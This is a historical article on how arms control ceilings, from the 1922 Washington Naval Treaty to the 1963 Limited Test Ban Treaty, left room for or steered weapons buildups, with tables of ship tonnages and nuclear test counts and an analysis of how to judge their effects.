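# Arms control ceilings that legitimized weapons buildup below the limit

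## How a limit can make room for growth

In arms control agreements, states agree to restrict the weapons they build, test, deploy or sell. Some agreements abolish a whole class of weapon, but many set a limit and leave the parties free to build up to it or to build weapons it does not cover. Large buildups followed several of the best-known limits: the naval treaties of the 1920s, the nuclear test ban of 1963, and the ceilings on long-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between 1969 and 1979. People have long disputed whether the agreements caused that growth, steered it or merely came before it, and the dispute has returned with proposals to limit the computing power and capabilities of AI systems.

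Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the classic warning about partial limits at a White House meeting in 1969, months before he led the American delegation at SALT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had asked why anyone should prefer the most comprehensive agreement to a more limited one. Smith replied that when you leave weapons systems open, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and you may fool yourself about what you have achieved.

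The historian Stephan Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, dates the remark to June 1969 in his text and to 17 July in his footnote. July is correct, because the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* come from a file dated 17 July 1969 and the participants discuss a presidential trip that began on 26 July. The remark was made in the Review Group, a committee of senior officials that prepared business for the National Security Council. Kieninger's footnote wrongly places it in a meeting of the Council itself. The minutes paraphrase the speakers, so some of the famous wording may be the note-taker's. The June date may come from confusion with a Review Group meeting on 19 June, where Smith said, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day, that without control of technology the arms race "could continue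 and even be more expensive".

In July the officials were considering five possible packages. The main difference between the third and the fourth was a ban on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which are warheads carried on one missile but aimed at separate targets. The fifth added limits on improving the quality of missiles. Smith wanted the broadest agreement the United States could verify, both because of diversion and because the more an agreement prohibited, the sooner a violation would show, since any new missile would be a warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, found the two broadest packages militarily unacceptable.

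Even a very broad agreement leaves something out. Smith's agency had drafted a proposal called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen strategic forces on both sides, including bombers. At the June meeting General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, objected that it would fix the number of bombers but not cover their weapons, so a party could fit old bombers with new air-launched ballistic missiles. Smith was untroubled, saying that the United States was well ahead in bombers and would gain from being free to modernize them. Although he had warned about permitted channels, he was ready to keep one open where it suited his own side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three standing aims of arms control, beside disarmament and stability, meaning that states try to write limits that bear harder on their rivals than on themselves. A gap in an agreement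 may therefore be either an oversight or something a party bargained to keep.

### What the limits count

A launcher is a missile silo, a mobile launcher or a submarine tube, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive that a missile carries. The SALT agreements mostly counted launchers, partly because satellites can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are inside. At the July meeting, the CIA's representative said everyone agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on deploying MIRVs by its own means alone.

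The unit a limit counts matters a great deal. Kieninger explains that the number of American land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) had stopped at 1,054, but MIRVs made it possible to double or triple the number of warheads on the same sites. MIRVs also reduced the number of missiles needed for a surprise attack. An attacker with one warhead per missile uses at least one missile for every silo it destroys, while a missile with three warheads can threaten three silos. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* described the real flaw in SALT II, the 1979 treaty, as counting delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) just as warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate.

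Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. A limit on the yield of tests caps the size of each explosion but not the number of tests a country carries out.

Legally, a freeze holds a quantity at its current level, while a ceiling sets a maximum that may be above, at or below what the parties already have. In practice the two overlap, and a Defense Department history uses both words for SALT. A freeze can also leave some room to grow. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that the 1972 agreement froze ICBM launchers but let the Soviet Union finish those it was building.

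A ban sets the permitted number at zero, but only for the class of weapon it defines. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty won praise for eliminating an entire category of weapons, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that it covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and bound only two countries. Missiles of the same range on ships or aircraft remained legal. Export guidelines, which supplier states adopt for their own sales, are looser still. They usually lack the force of a treaty and do not restrict what a country builds for its own forces.

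### Four effects and the evidence each needs

Critics who say an agreement "allowed" a buildup may mean any of four effects, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Headroom is the gap between a ceiling and the forces a party already had when it agreed to the ceiling, counted in the same unit. It can differ between parties and between categories of weapon. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) described such a case under SALT II. The United States had reached the ceiling of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, while the Soviet Union still had room. Under the overall ceiling on missiles and bombers, the Soviet Union had no room left and was dismantling old weapons to deploy new ones, while the United States was far below the limit. These positions show how much room remained in 1985, six years after signature, and calculating headroom as defined here would require the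 counts for 1979.

Diversion is a shift of effort from what an agreement limits to what it leaves unlimited. Evidence of diversion must at least show growth in something the agreement does not limit, such as the number of warheads under a cap on launchers or the number of tests under a cap on yield. This growth alone does not prove diversion, which also requires that the money or engineers would otherwise have gone into the limited weapon. A program that was already running at full speed before the agreement was signed is therefore weak evidence of diversion, even if it produces a great deal afterwards.

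A hypothetical country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each and accepts a ceiling of 1,200 launchers in an agreement that doesn't limit warheads. Over the following years, it builds 200 more missiles, which brings it up to the ceiling, and puts three warheads on every missile, which the agreement doesn't restrict. Its total rises from 1,000 warheads to 3,600.

| Part of the growth | Warheads added | Effect |
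|---|---|---|
| One warhead on each of the 200 new missiles | 200 | Headroom |
| Two extra warheads on each of the 1,000 old missiles | 2,000 | Diversion, if effort shifted |
| Two extra warheads on each of the 200 new missiles | 400 | Both together |

The 400 warheads in the last row required both room for additional missiles and freedom to put more warheads on each one, so assigning them to either effect alone is arbitrary. A stricter launcher limit would have done little, because a freeze at 1,000 launchers would have left no room for additional missiles but still permitted 3,000 warheads.

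Designing to the limit means building a weapon so that it falls just inside a threshold. Suppose an agreement restricts "heavy" missiles and defines them as those above 100 tons. One new missile of 98 tons is weak evidence of designing to the limit, since its engineers may have wanted a 98-ton missile anyway. Four new types between 96 and 99 tons, with nothing between 100 and 110, would be much harder to explain without the threshold. An early drawing of a 108-ton missile that the designers later cut down would be stronger evidence still. A 99-ton missile complies with the agreement, even if it does most of what the negotiators meant to prevent.

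Legitimation means using an agreement to justify activity inside its limits as acceptable or required. For example, a minister might tell parliament that 200 new missiles are proper because the treaty permits them, or a general might tell a budget committee that the country must build them because the other side is entitled to the same number. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, observed that American deployed warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980 and Soviet ones tripled, and that many liberals concluded in despair that arms control "simply legitimized the continuing arms race". Those critics were inferring legitimation from the size of the buildup. Establishing it would require evidence that the people who ordered or defended the weapons cited SALT as their reason. Even that would leave some doubt, because officials who want a weapon for other reasons will often use whatever argument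 is available.

### Growth after an agreement and growth because of it

A buildup can meet the tests for headroom and diversion even if the agreement did not cause it. The country in the example ended with 3,600 warheads. If its planners had intended before the talks to keep 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, the agreement might have caused all 2,600 additions. If they had already decided to put three warheads on each of the 1,000 missiles, it might have caused only the last 600. And if they had planned 1,500 missiles with three warheads each, they would have reached 4,500, so the agreement kept them 900 below their plan. The growth is the same in all three cases, so counting warheads before and after the agreement cannot distinguish between them.

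The judgment in each case therefore depends on what would probably have happened without the limit. Downs and his co-authors similarly measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe that alternative, they suggest using either the status quo at signature or a projection from the yearly rate of change before it. They admit that both substitutes are crude, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. If the country in the example had been adding 100 missiles a year, the trend would have taken it to 1,500 after five years. Its actual 1,200 is 200 above the status quo and 300 below the trend, so one can call the same agreement permissive or restrictive depending on the baseline.

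People arguing about arms control often rely on one of these baselines without naming it. At the July 1969 meeting, Smith remarked that some observers thought the United States was doing more nuclear testing under the limited test ban than before it. That is a comparison with the status quo, which doesn't show how much testing there would have been without a ban. Defenders of agreements tend to prefer forecasts. An American involved in SALT I recalled for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have 12,000 strategic defense sites by 1975. It ended up with a hundred, the number the treaty on missile defenses allowed after amendment, and the speaker considered this a great accomplishment. Perhaps it was, but its size depends entirely on the estimate. Nixon had little faith in such figures. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security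 Council Meeting* from June 1969, he complains that the intelligence community had been 50 percent too low for 1965–1968.

Selection also makes a ceiling's effect hard to judge, because states choose which agreements to sign and seldom spend years negotiating limits they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare such states to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they pick easy pieces. So a ceiling is likely to be close to or above what the parties already planned to build. When forces later rise to meet it, the ceiling may have been set to fit those plans and had no effect on them. Budgets, orders and staff papers from before the negotiation are therefore better evidence than anything officials said once they had a treaty to defend.

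Smith was comparing a limited agreement with a comprehensive one, not with having no agreement, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same weapons. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, states that the United States had no plans to add land-based launchers, while its MIRV program would take the Minuteman missile force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100. By this account, the launcher freeze can hardly have caused the doubling, which was already planned. A ban on MIRVs would have stopped it if both sides had accepted one and kept to it.

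## Naval limits between the world wars

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were entering a battleship race that they could hardly afford. That November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington with a plan to stop it. He proposed that the three navies scrap a total of 66 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), amounting to 1,878,043 tons, and build no more for ten years (Associated Press, 1921). The Washington Naval Treaty, which France and Italy also signed on 6 February 1922, kept most of this plan.

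The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists every capital ship each power could keep. It sets ceilings in tons of standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel.

| | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Capital ship ceiling | Aircraft carrier ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
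| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The battleship ceilings left almost no room for new ships. Britain, France and Italy were already above theirs and would come down as old ships wore out. Japan was 13,680 tons below its ceiling, less than half the 35,000 tons the treaty allowed for a single battleship. The United States used its margin for two ships already under construction, giving up two old ones in exchange.

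*Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) traces the bargaining over carrier limits through the British records. Hughes first offered the United States and Britain 80,000 tons each, the Italians complained that their share would buy only one ship, and one delegation after another asked for more until the figure reached 135,000. The American navy's only carrier at that point was a converted coal ship of under 13,000 tons, so the limit let it add more than 120,000 tons. The treaty also diverted existing construction into carriers by letting each power convert two hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battle cruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two hulls of its own.

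The defence of the treaty rests on what would have happened to battleships without it. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* reports that the US Navy first proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. That would have allowed the Americans about twice the fleet they ended up keeping. Hughes overruled his admirals. Part of the race might have ended anyway, since Congress was already underfunding the American program and by October 1921 none of the six new battle cruisers was near launching. But the treaty also eliminated ships that a budget cut would probably have spared. The battleship *Washington* was already afloat, and the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

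### Why 10,000 tons and 8 inches

Hughes's opening plan also limited smaller warships, allowing the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000. Negotiations over these limits broke down because of submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and on 28 December 1921 Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, replied that Britain would then build whatever auxiliary craft it needed to deal with them. A month earlier the prime minister, David Lloyd George, had told him much the same, because submarines threatened Britain's food supply. The lack of any limit on cruiser numbers was therefore deliberate. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted.

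That same morning Hughes proposed that no warship other than a capital ship or carrier should exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches in caliber. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, agreed that some limit was necessary, since otherwise a country could build cruisers that were "capital ships in disguise". The rule was meant to protect the battleship ceiling, not to restrain cruisers as such.

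The 8-inch figure came from Hughes's November plan, and before that from American naval advice in October. The origin of the 10,000-ton figure is less clear. In Gamble's account of the debate, the French admiral asks why tonnage needs a limit at all, but nobody argues for 10,000 over 8,000 or 12,000. Naval Gazing gives the usual explanation, that the limit was based on Britain's Hawkins class, but this is an inference from how closely the numbers match. The Hawkins ships displaced about 9,800 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns, so a slightly lower limit would have put Britain's newest large cruisers over it.

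Most other modern cruisers were much smaller. The American Omaha class displaced about 7,000 tons and Japan's standard type about 5,500, and both had guns of 6 inches or less. Under the limit, a new cruiser could be 200 tons larger than Britain's largest, about 3,000 tons larger than an Omaha and about 4,500 tons larger than Japan's standard type.

Navies may have been heading toward 10,000-ton cruisers even without the Washington treaty. A passage from Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers*, quoted in the forum thread *AHC/WI*, describes a French admiral who argued that France should build 10,000-ton cruisers with 7- or 8-inch guns because the Treaty of Versailles held German ships to 10,000 tons. A British officer, Dreyer, feared that cruisers would keep getting bigger and regretted that the Hawkins class had started the trend. The quotation is secondhand, but if it is accurate, the large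 cruiser did not originate with the Washington treaty, which may even have prevented a still larger one.

### The maximum becomes the standard

Late in 1922 Japan laid down two cruisers designed around the time of the conference, with a planned displacement of about 7,100 tons and guns just under 8 inches. From 1924 Japan and Britain built cruisers up to the full 10,000-ton limit, and the United States followed in 1926. Admirals had to plan for the strongest cruiser an enemy could legally own, and because of the limit they all knew what that was. An 8,000-ton ship would have been cheaper but outclassed at launch. Britain tried a reduced version with six guns instead of eight, but built only two.

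The table shows how many cruisers with roughly 8-inch guns the three navies built after 1922 and the limits they accepted at London in 1930. It excludes six Japanese ships originally designed for smaller guns.

| | About 10,000 tons | Smaller | London limit (ships) | London limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 13 | 2 | 15 | 146,800 |
| United States | 18 | 0 | 18 | 180,000 |
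| Japan | 8 | 4 | 12 | 108,400 |

Contemporaries blamed the treaty for the new cruisers. In 1927 Time reported that a limit on size without a limit on numbers had produced "a new type of super-cruiser". This explains the ships' size convincingly, because three navies with different needs converged on one tonnage and one caliber. It is less convincing about why they built cruisers at all. The battleship holiday did free money and shipyards, but Britain also needed to replace war-worn cruisers and was concerned about unemployed shipbuilders, so it would surely have ordered some cruisers without a treaty.

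The three powers tried and failed to close the gap at Geneva between 20 June and 4 August 1927. France and Italy stayed away. According to the British account in Hansard (1927), the record of Parliament, Britain wanted to fix the number of 10,000-ton cruisers and hold nearly all the rest to 6-inch guns and 7,500 tons, later 6,000. The Americans wanted a cap on total tonnage and the right to use all of it for ships of the largest size. Britain had long trade routes and bases along them, so it wanted many cruisers. The United States had few bases in the western Pacific, and the 1922 treaty had barred it from fortifying new ones there, so it wanted long-range ships.

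United Press Association's *Smaller Cruisers* reported that by February 1936 the Admiralty held that 10,000 tons had always been excessive for a cruiser. Yet Britain had accepted that limit in 1921 and built thirteen ships to it.

The London treaty of April 1930 finally limited cruiser numbers, largely at existing levels. Japan's limit of 108,400 tons exactly matched eight ships of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100, all of them already built or under construction. Britain's fifteen were also built or under construction, while the four surviving Hawkins cruisers were due for replacement by 1936, as the navy minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1930). The United States, however, had ten such cruisers built or on the slipways and was allowed eighteen, five fewer than the 23 it had planned. It built all eight of the additional ships the treaty allowed.

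In 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which set the authorized size of the navy at the limits of the Washington and London treaties. The act is direct evidence of legitimation because it turned the ceilings into building targets. Japan's conduct in Asia and the wish to create jobs were also reasons to build, so the treaties explain the planned size of the fleet more than the decision to expand it.

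The 1930 London treaty also shifted cruiser building toward smaller guns. It put cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches in the restricted class, so Japan designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, then replaced them with 8-inch guns once the treaties had lapsed. The United States and Britain responded with large 6-inch cruisers. The 1922 treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so Japan planned *Ryūjō* at 8,000 tons to exempt it. The London treaty brought small carriers under the ceiling and, according to the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited their guns to 6.1 inches.

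### The Deutschland class

Germany was outside the Washington system. The Treaty of Versailles let it replace its old battleships, but only with ships of up to 10,000 tons, which the victors expected to be coastal defence vessels. German designers considered ships ranging from a slow, heavily armored one with 15-inch guns to a fast cruiser with 8-inch guns. They settled on a combination that neither treaty's negotiators had anticipated. *Deutschland*, laid down in 1929, had six 11-inch guns and diesel engines that gave it great range. It was more heavily armed than any treaty cruiser and faster than nearly every battleship.

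Germany's *Deutschland* class is the strongest example of designing to the limit. In the early sketches, weight stayed fixed while everything else varied. Missile builders later did the same with a range limit. Germany declared 10,000 tons for each ship, but the three it built exceeded the limit, displacing between about 10,600 and 12,300 tons. France began the 26,500-ton *Dunkerque* in 1932 to hunt them, using battleship tonnage the Washington treaty had left it, and Germany replied with *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*.

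### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet of up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total naval tonnage. Within that total, Germany could build submarines up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to full parity if it judged that circumstances required it. The treaty limits then in force allowed Britain 1,201,700 tons, so Germany could have 420,595 tons, including 183,750 tons of battleships. This was nearly four times the active fleet of about 108,000 tons that Germany had been allowed under the Treaty of Versailles, which had also banned it from having submarines.

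Britain did not consult France before signing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, which set aside part of the peace treaty that Britain and France had imposed on Germany. The agreement clearly legitimized German weapons, because Britain accepted on 18 June submarines that had been illegal the day before.

Causation is much harder to establish, because Germany had already started building. It ordered the submarine *U-35* on 25 March 1935, the day Hitler began talks with British ministers in Berlin and asked for his 35 percent. In April it told Britain that it was building twelve submarines. It laid down *Gneisenau* in May and *Scharnhorst* three days before the signing, and its first new submarine entered service eleven days after. This is good evidence for the British argument that Germany would rearm with or without permission, and that a ceiling was better than none. The historian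 Joseph Maiolo finds in the Admiralty's papers that the naval staff also hoped to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet, which Britain knew how to beat, and away from one built to raid trade.

When war began in September 1939, Germany had two new battleships in service, each of about 32,100 tons instead of the declared 26,000. Together with the three Deutschlands, they totaled about 99,000 tons, little more than half the battleship allowance. *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*, laid down in 1936 but still unfinished, would have raised the total to around 182,000 tons, almost exactly the ceiling. These two ships are the best evidence that the headroom mattered, although France was building new battleships by 1936, which gave Germany another reason to build them. No German carrier entered service. Germany had 57 submarines and had claimed its right to parity in December 1938.

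For most of the period, German shipyard capacity limited the fleet more than the agreement did. Early in 1939 Hitler ordered Plan Z, which called for a fleet with ten battleships and four carriers by 1948, too large for the 35 percent limit. He denounced the agreement on 28 April, but by September the shipyards had done almost no work on the plan's new ships.

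## The 1963 test ban and the move underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Unlike the naval treaties, which limited the size and number of ships, it limited only where a country could set off a nuclear explosion. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country's territory, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. The treaty did not limit the number or yield of these tests, and the superpowers agreed on a yield limit only in 1974.

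The signatories presented the treaty as a first step. In its preamble, they said they sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time". They had already spent most of five years trying to negotiate a complete ban.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Air samples reveal an atmospheric test, but an underground one may register only as a tremor that looks like an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, an international conference of scientists in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and nine out of ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Air Force analysts then concluded from a new series of American underground tests that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the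 Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has, but their work was so secret that the error took years to come to light.

The United States therefore insisted on sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later judged eight to ten sufficient, and Kennedy would consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested two or three at the end of 1962 and went no higher. He suspected the inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

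By 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections a year apart, though they also disagreed about how inspections would work. Even agreement on a number might not have produced a complete ban. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing in every environment. If they had testified against a treaty, the Senate would have rejected it. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) records that in June the Chiefs considered a comprehensive ban incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided adequate inspection on the ground. The memorandum adds that a treaty permitting underground tests would not need such inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev gave this as his reason on 2 July when he accepted the kind of limited ban he had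 rejected until that spring.

Some Americans had wanted the underground exemption from the start. In September 1958 Edward Teller, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked that any partial ban allow underground tests. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, proposed banning only atmospheric tests. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, objected that any permitted testing could become a loophole for countries that did not yet have the bomb. President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a version of McCone's plan that April, but it was rejected. The exemption was a way around the inspection dispute, but the weapons laboratories also wanted to keep it.

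Once the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections. It kept calling for a comprehensive ban but maintained that each country's own seismic instruments were enough to verify one, according to an official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

### Counting the tests

The table uses annual counts from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. "Open" means tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The world columns include British, French, Chinese and Indian tests.

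| Year | US open | US underground | Soviet open | Soviet underground | World open | World underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 101 | 15 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 59 | 12 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 117 | 61 |
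| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 59 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 57 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 67 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 6 | 73 |
| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 66 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 55 |
| 1971 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 6 | 47 |
| 1972 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 51 |
| 1973 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 17 | 7 | 41 |
| 1974 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 21 | 10 | 45 |
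| 1975 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 44 |

These figures match the U.S. Department of Energy's official list in *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), which classifies the four open tests of 1963 as joint tests with Britain. They also match the official Russian list, as summarized by the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

Gerber (2023), in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, makes the common claim that underground testing "actually increased" after the treaty. For the United States, whether this is true depends on the starting year. The country carried out its first underground explosion in 1951 and began testing year-round in Nevada in September 1961. Its busiest year of underground testing was 1962, before the treaty, and it never quite matched that number of tests afterwards.

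Soviet testing changed far more. The Soviet Union had carried out 136 open tests in 1961 and 1962 and only two underground. It then stopped testing from 26 December 1962 to 14 March 1964, partly to prepare for large-scale underground testing. By 1972 it was carrying out 24 underground tests a year. This is good evidence of diversion, since a program that had tested almost entirely in the open moved to the one environment the treaty did not ban.

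Whether total testing increased depends on the baseline. The next table gives average tests per year in all environments, calculated from the same counts.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 19 | 8 | 29 |
| 1955–58 | 36 | 16 | 57 |
| 1959–60 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1962 (record year) | 96 | 79 | 178 |
| 1955–62 | 31 | 25 | 60 |
| 1964–73 (after the treaty) | 39 | 17 | 63 |

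Testing after the treaty was double the 1950s average but almost two-thirds lower than in 1962. Any testing was an increase over the moratorium that the three powers observed from November 1958 to September 1961, but the treaty did not cause that increase, because the moratorium had collapsed two years earlier.

The record year, 1962, is a poor baseline partly because the coming treaty contributed to the peak. An account of American testing published by the Federation of American Scientists attributes the surge before the treaty to the expectation that open testing would soon stop. Measuring from the peak therefore makes the ban look more restrictive than it was. The average for 1955–62 is probably the fairest baseline, because it covers both the quiet years and the surge. Compared with that average, the world total hardly changed, while American testing rose by about a quarter and Soviet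 testing fell by about a third. By this measure, the observers Gerard Smith mentioned in 1969 were right that American testing had grown, though it had shrunk compared with 1962.

A count of tests also leaves out their size. *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates the combined yield of all Soviet tests at about 285 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Tests in 1961 and 1962 account for 220 of those megatons. Soviet tests after 1963 released 38 megatons in total, about as much as American tests over the same period.

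The test count understates the number of underground explosions. Fedchenko notes that the United States from 1963 and the Soviet Union from 1965 sometimes set off several devices at once, mainly to save money, and that the official lists count each group as one test. The Soviet Union's 715 tests involved 969 explosions. However, 124 of those tests were civilian projects, such as making underground cavities and stimulating oil wells. These began in 1965, so the later Soviet figures overstate military testing.

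### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards

On 12 August 1963, a week after the signing, the Joint Chiefs set out their terms for supporting the treaty. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the ban would prevent the United States from catching up. The United States was probably ahead in small battlefield weapons, but the Soviet Union could probably close that gap by testing underground. The Chiefs were willing to accept these disadvantages if the government adopted four safeguards:

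- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Chiefs' most serious worry was political. They feared that "euphoria in the West" would make the United States and its allies less willing to keep spending on defense. The first two safeguards committed the government in advance not to relax in this way. Besides the safeguards, the Chiefs had other reasons to support the treaty, above all the hope that it would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing.

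Kennedy adopted the conditions almost in full. The Senate's majority and minority leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that he put his assurances in writing. In his 10 September *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) promised that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward", with the money, equipment and staff it needed. He also promised strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better detection. He hoped for a more comprehensive treaty one day, but said the underground program would continue until other countries changed their policies.

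After announcing that he would vote for the treaty, Dirksen told reporters that the letter would help calm other senators, according to the Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper. He then read it aloud in the Senate. In the debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a supporter of the treaty told a doubtful colleague that the executive branch meant to maintain American superiority through "intensive underground testing programs". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes Kennedy's assurances as instrumental in winning Dirksen's vote and, with it, the Senate's. But Dirksen helped arrange the letter and declared his vote before its release, so it may have mainly influenced the senators he hoped to reassure.

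The officials who wanted underground tests made them a condition of the treaty, and the president promised in writing that the tests would continue. This is much stronger evidence of legitimation than the size of a buildup.

### From promises to budgets and tests

On 24 August the Defense Department sent Congress its plans for the safeguards. Officials quoted in a Reuter report, Papers Past's *Testing by U.S*, put the cost at $100 million a year. A letter in the CIA's *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* cites an estimate of $200 million for test readiness alone and argues that even this was too low. The Pentagon soon had a separate budget table for its share of the program, the Office of the Historian's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* (1963).

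On 16 October, six days after the treaty entered into force, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress for another $17,945,000 for twelve construction projects at the weapons laboratories and the Nevada Test Site. This increased its construction authorization for the year by about a tenth. The largest item was a $5.9 million radiochemistry building at Livermore. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) contains the request, Kennedy's letter, and the Chiefs' criteria for judging the safeguards.

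The laboratories would probably have wanted most of these buildings even without a treaty. The commission told Congress that the buildings continued existing programs. Several would replace old wooden structures, Second World War barracks or trailers, and one was a $255,000 cafeteria extension. The safeguards gave the commission a good argument for the money when it might otherwise have struggled to get it, but the papers don't show which items it would have gone without if there had been no safeguards.

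The safeguard on underground testing protected a large program that already existed, but it did not set a rate of testing. Kennedy's letter to senators had noted that such testing was "now going on", and the United States set off more underground explosions in 1962 than in any year after the safeguards. The title of a file in the LBJ Presidential Library's *FY 1965 Underground Nuclear Test Program* (1964) indicates that the National Security Council met on 16 June 1964 to consider the next year's underground tests. The United States carried out 45 underground tests in 1964 and 56 in 1968. American tests then fell from 39 in 1970 to 24 in 1971, although the government had not changed the safeguard.

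Even so, the tests contributed a great deal to new weapons. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited the testing since 1963 with much of the effectiveness of the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles against defended targets. Without it, he said, the United States would have had systems at best "a fraction as effective". Walske was defending his own program, but if he was even roughly right, the underground exemption helped make possible the MIRVed missiles that the SALT negotiators later failed to ban.

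The U.S. government also stayed ready for years to resume the kinds of tests the treaty banned. An October 1968 plan, summarized in the human rights group ICAAD's archive on nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands, lists atmospheric, high-altitude and underwater tests that could begin two months after an order to proceed. President Ford relaxed this safeguard in January 1976. By then, underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, and staying ready to resume atmospheric testing was expensive.

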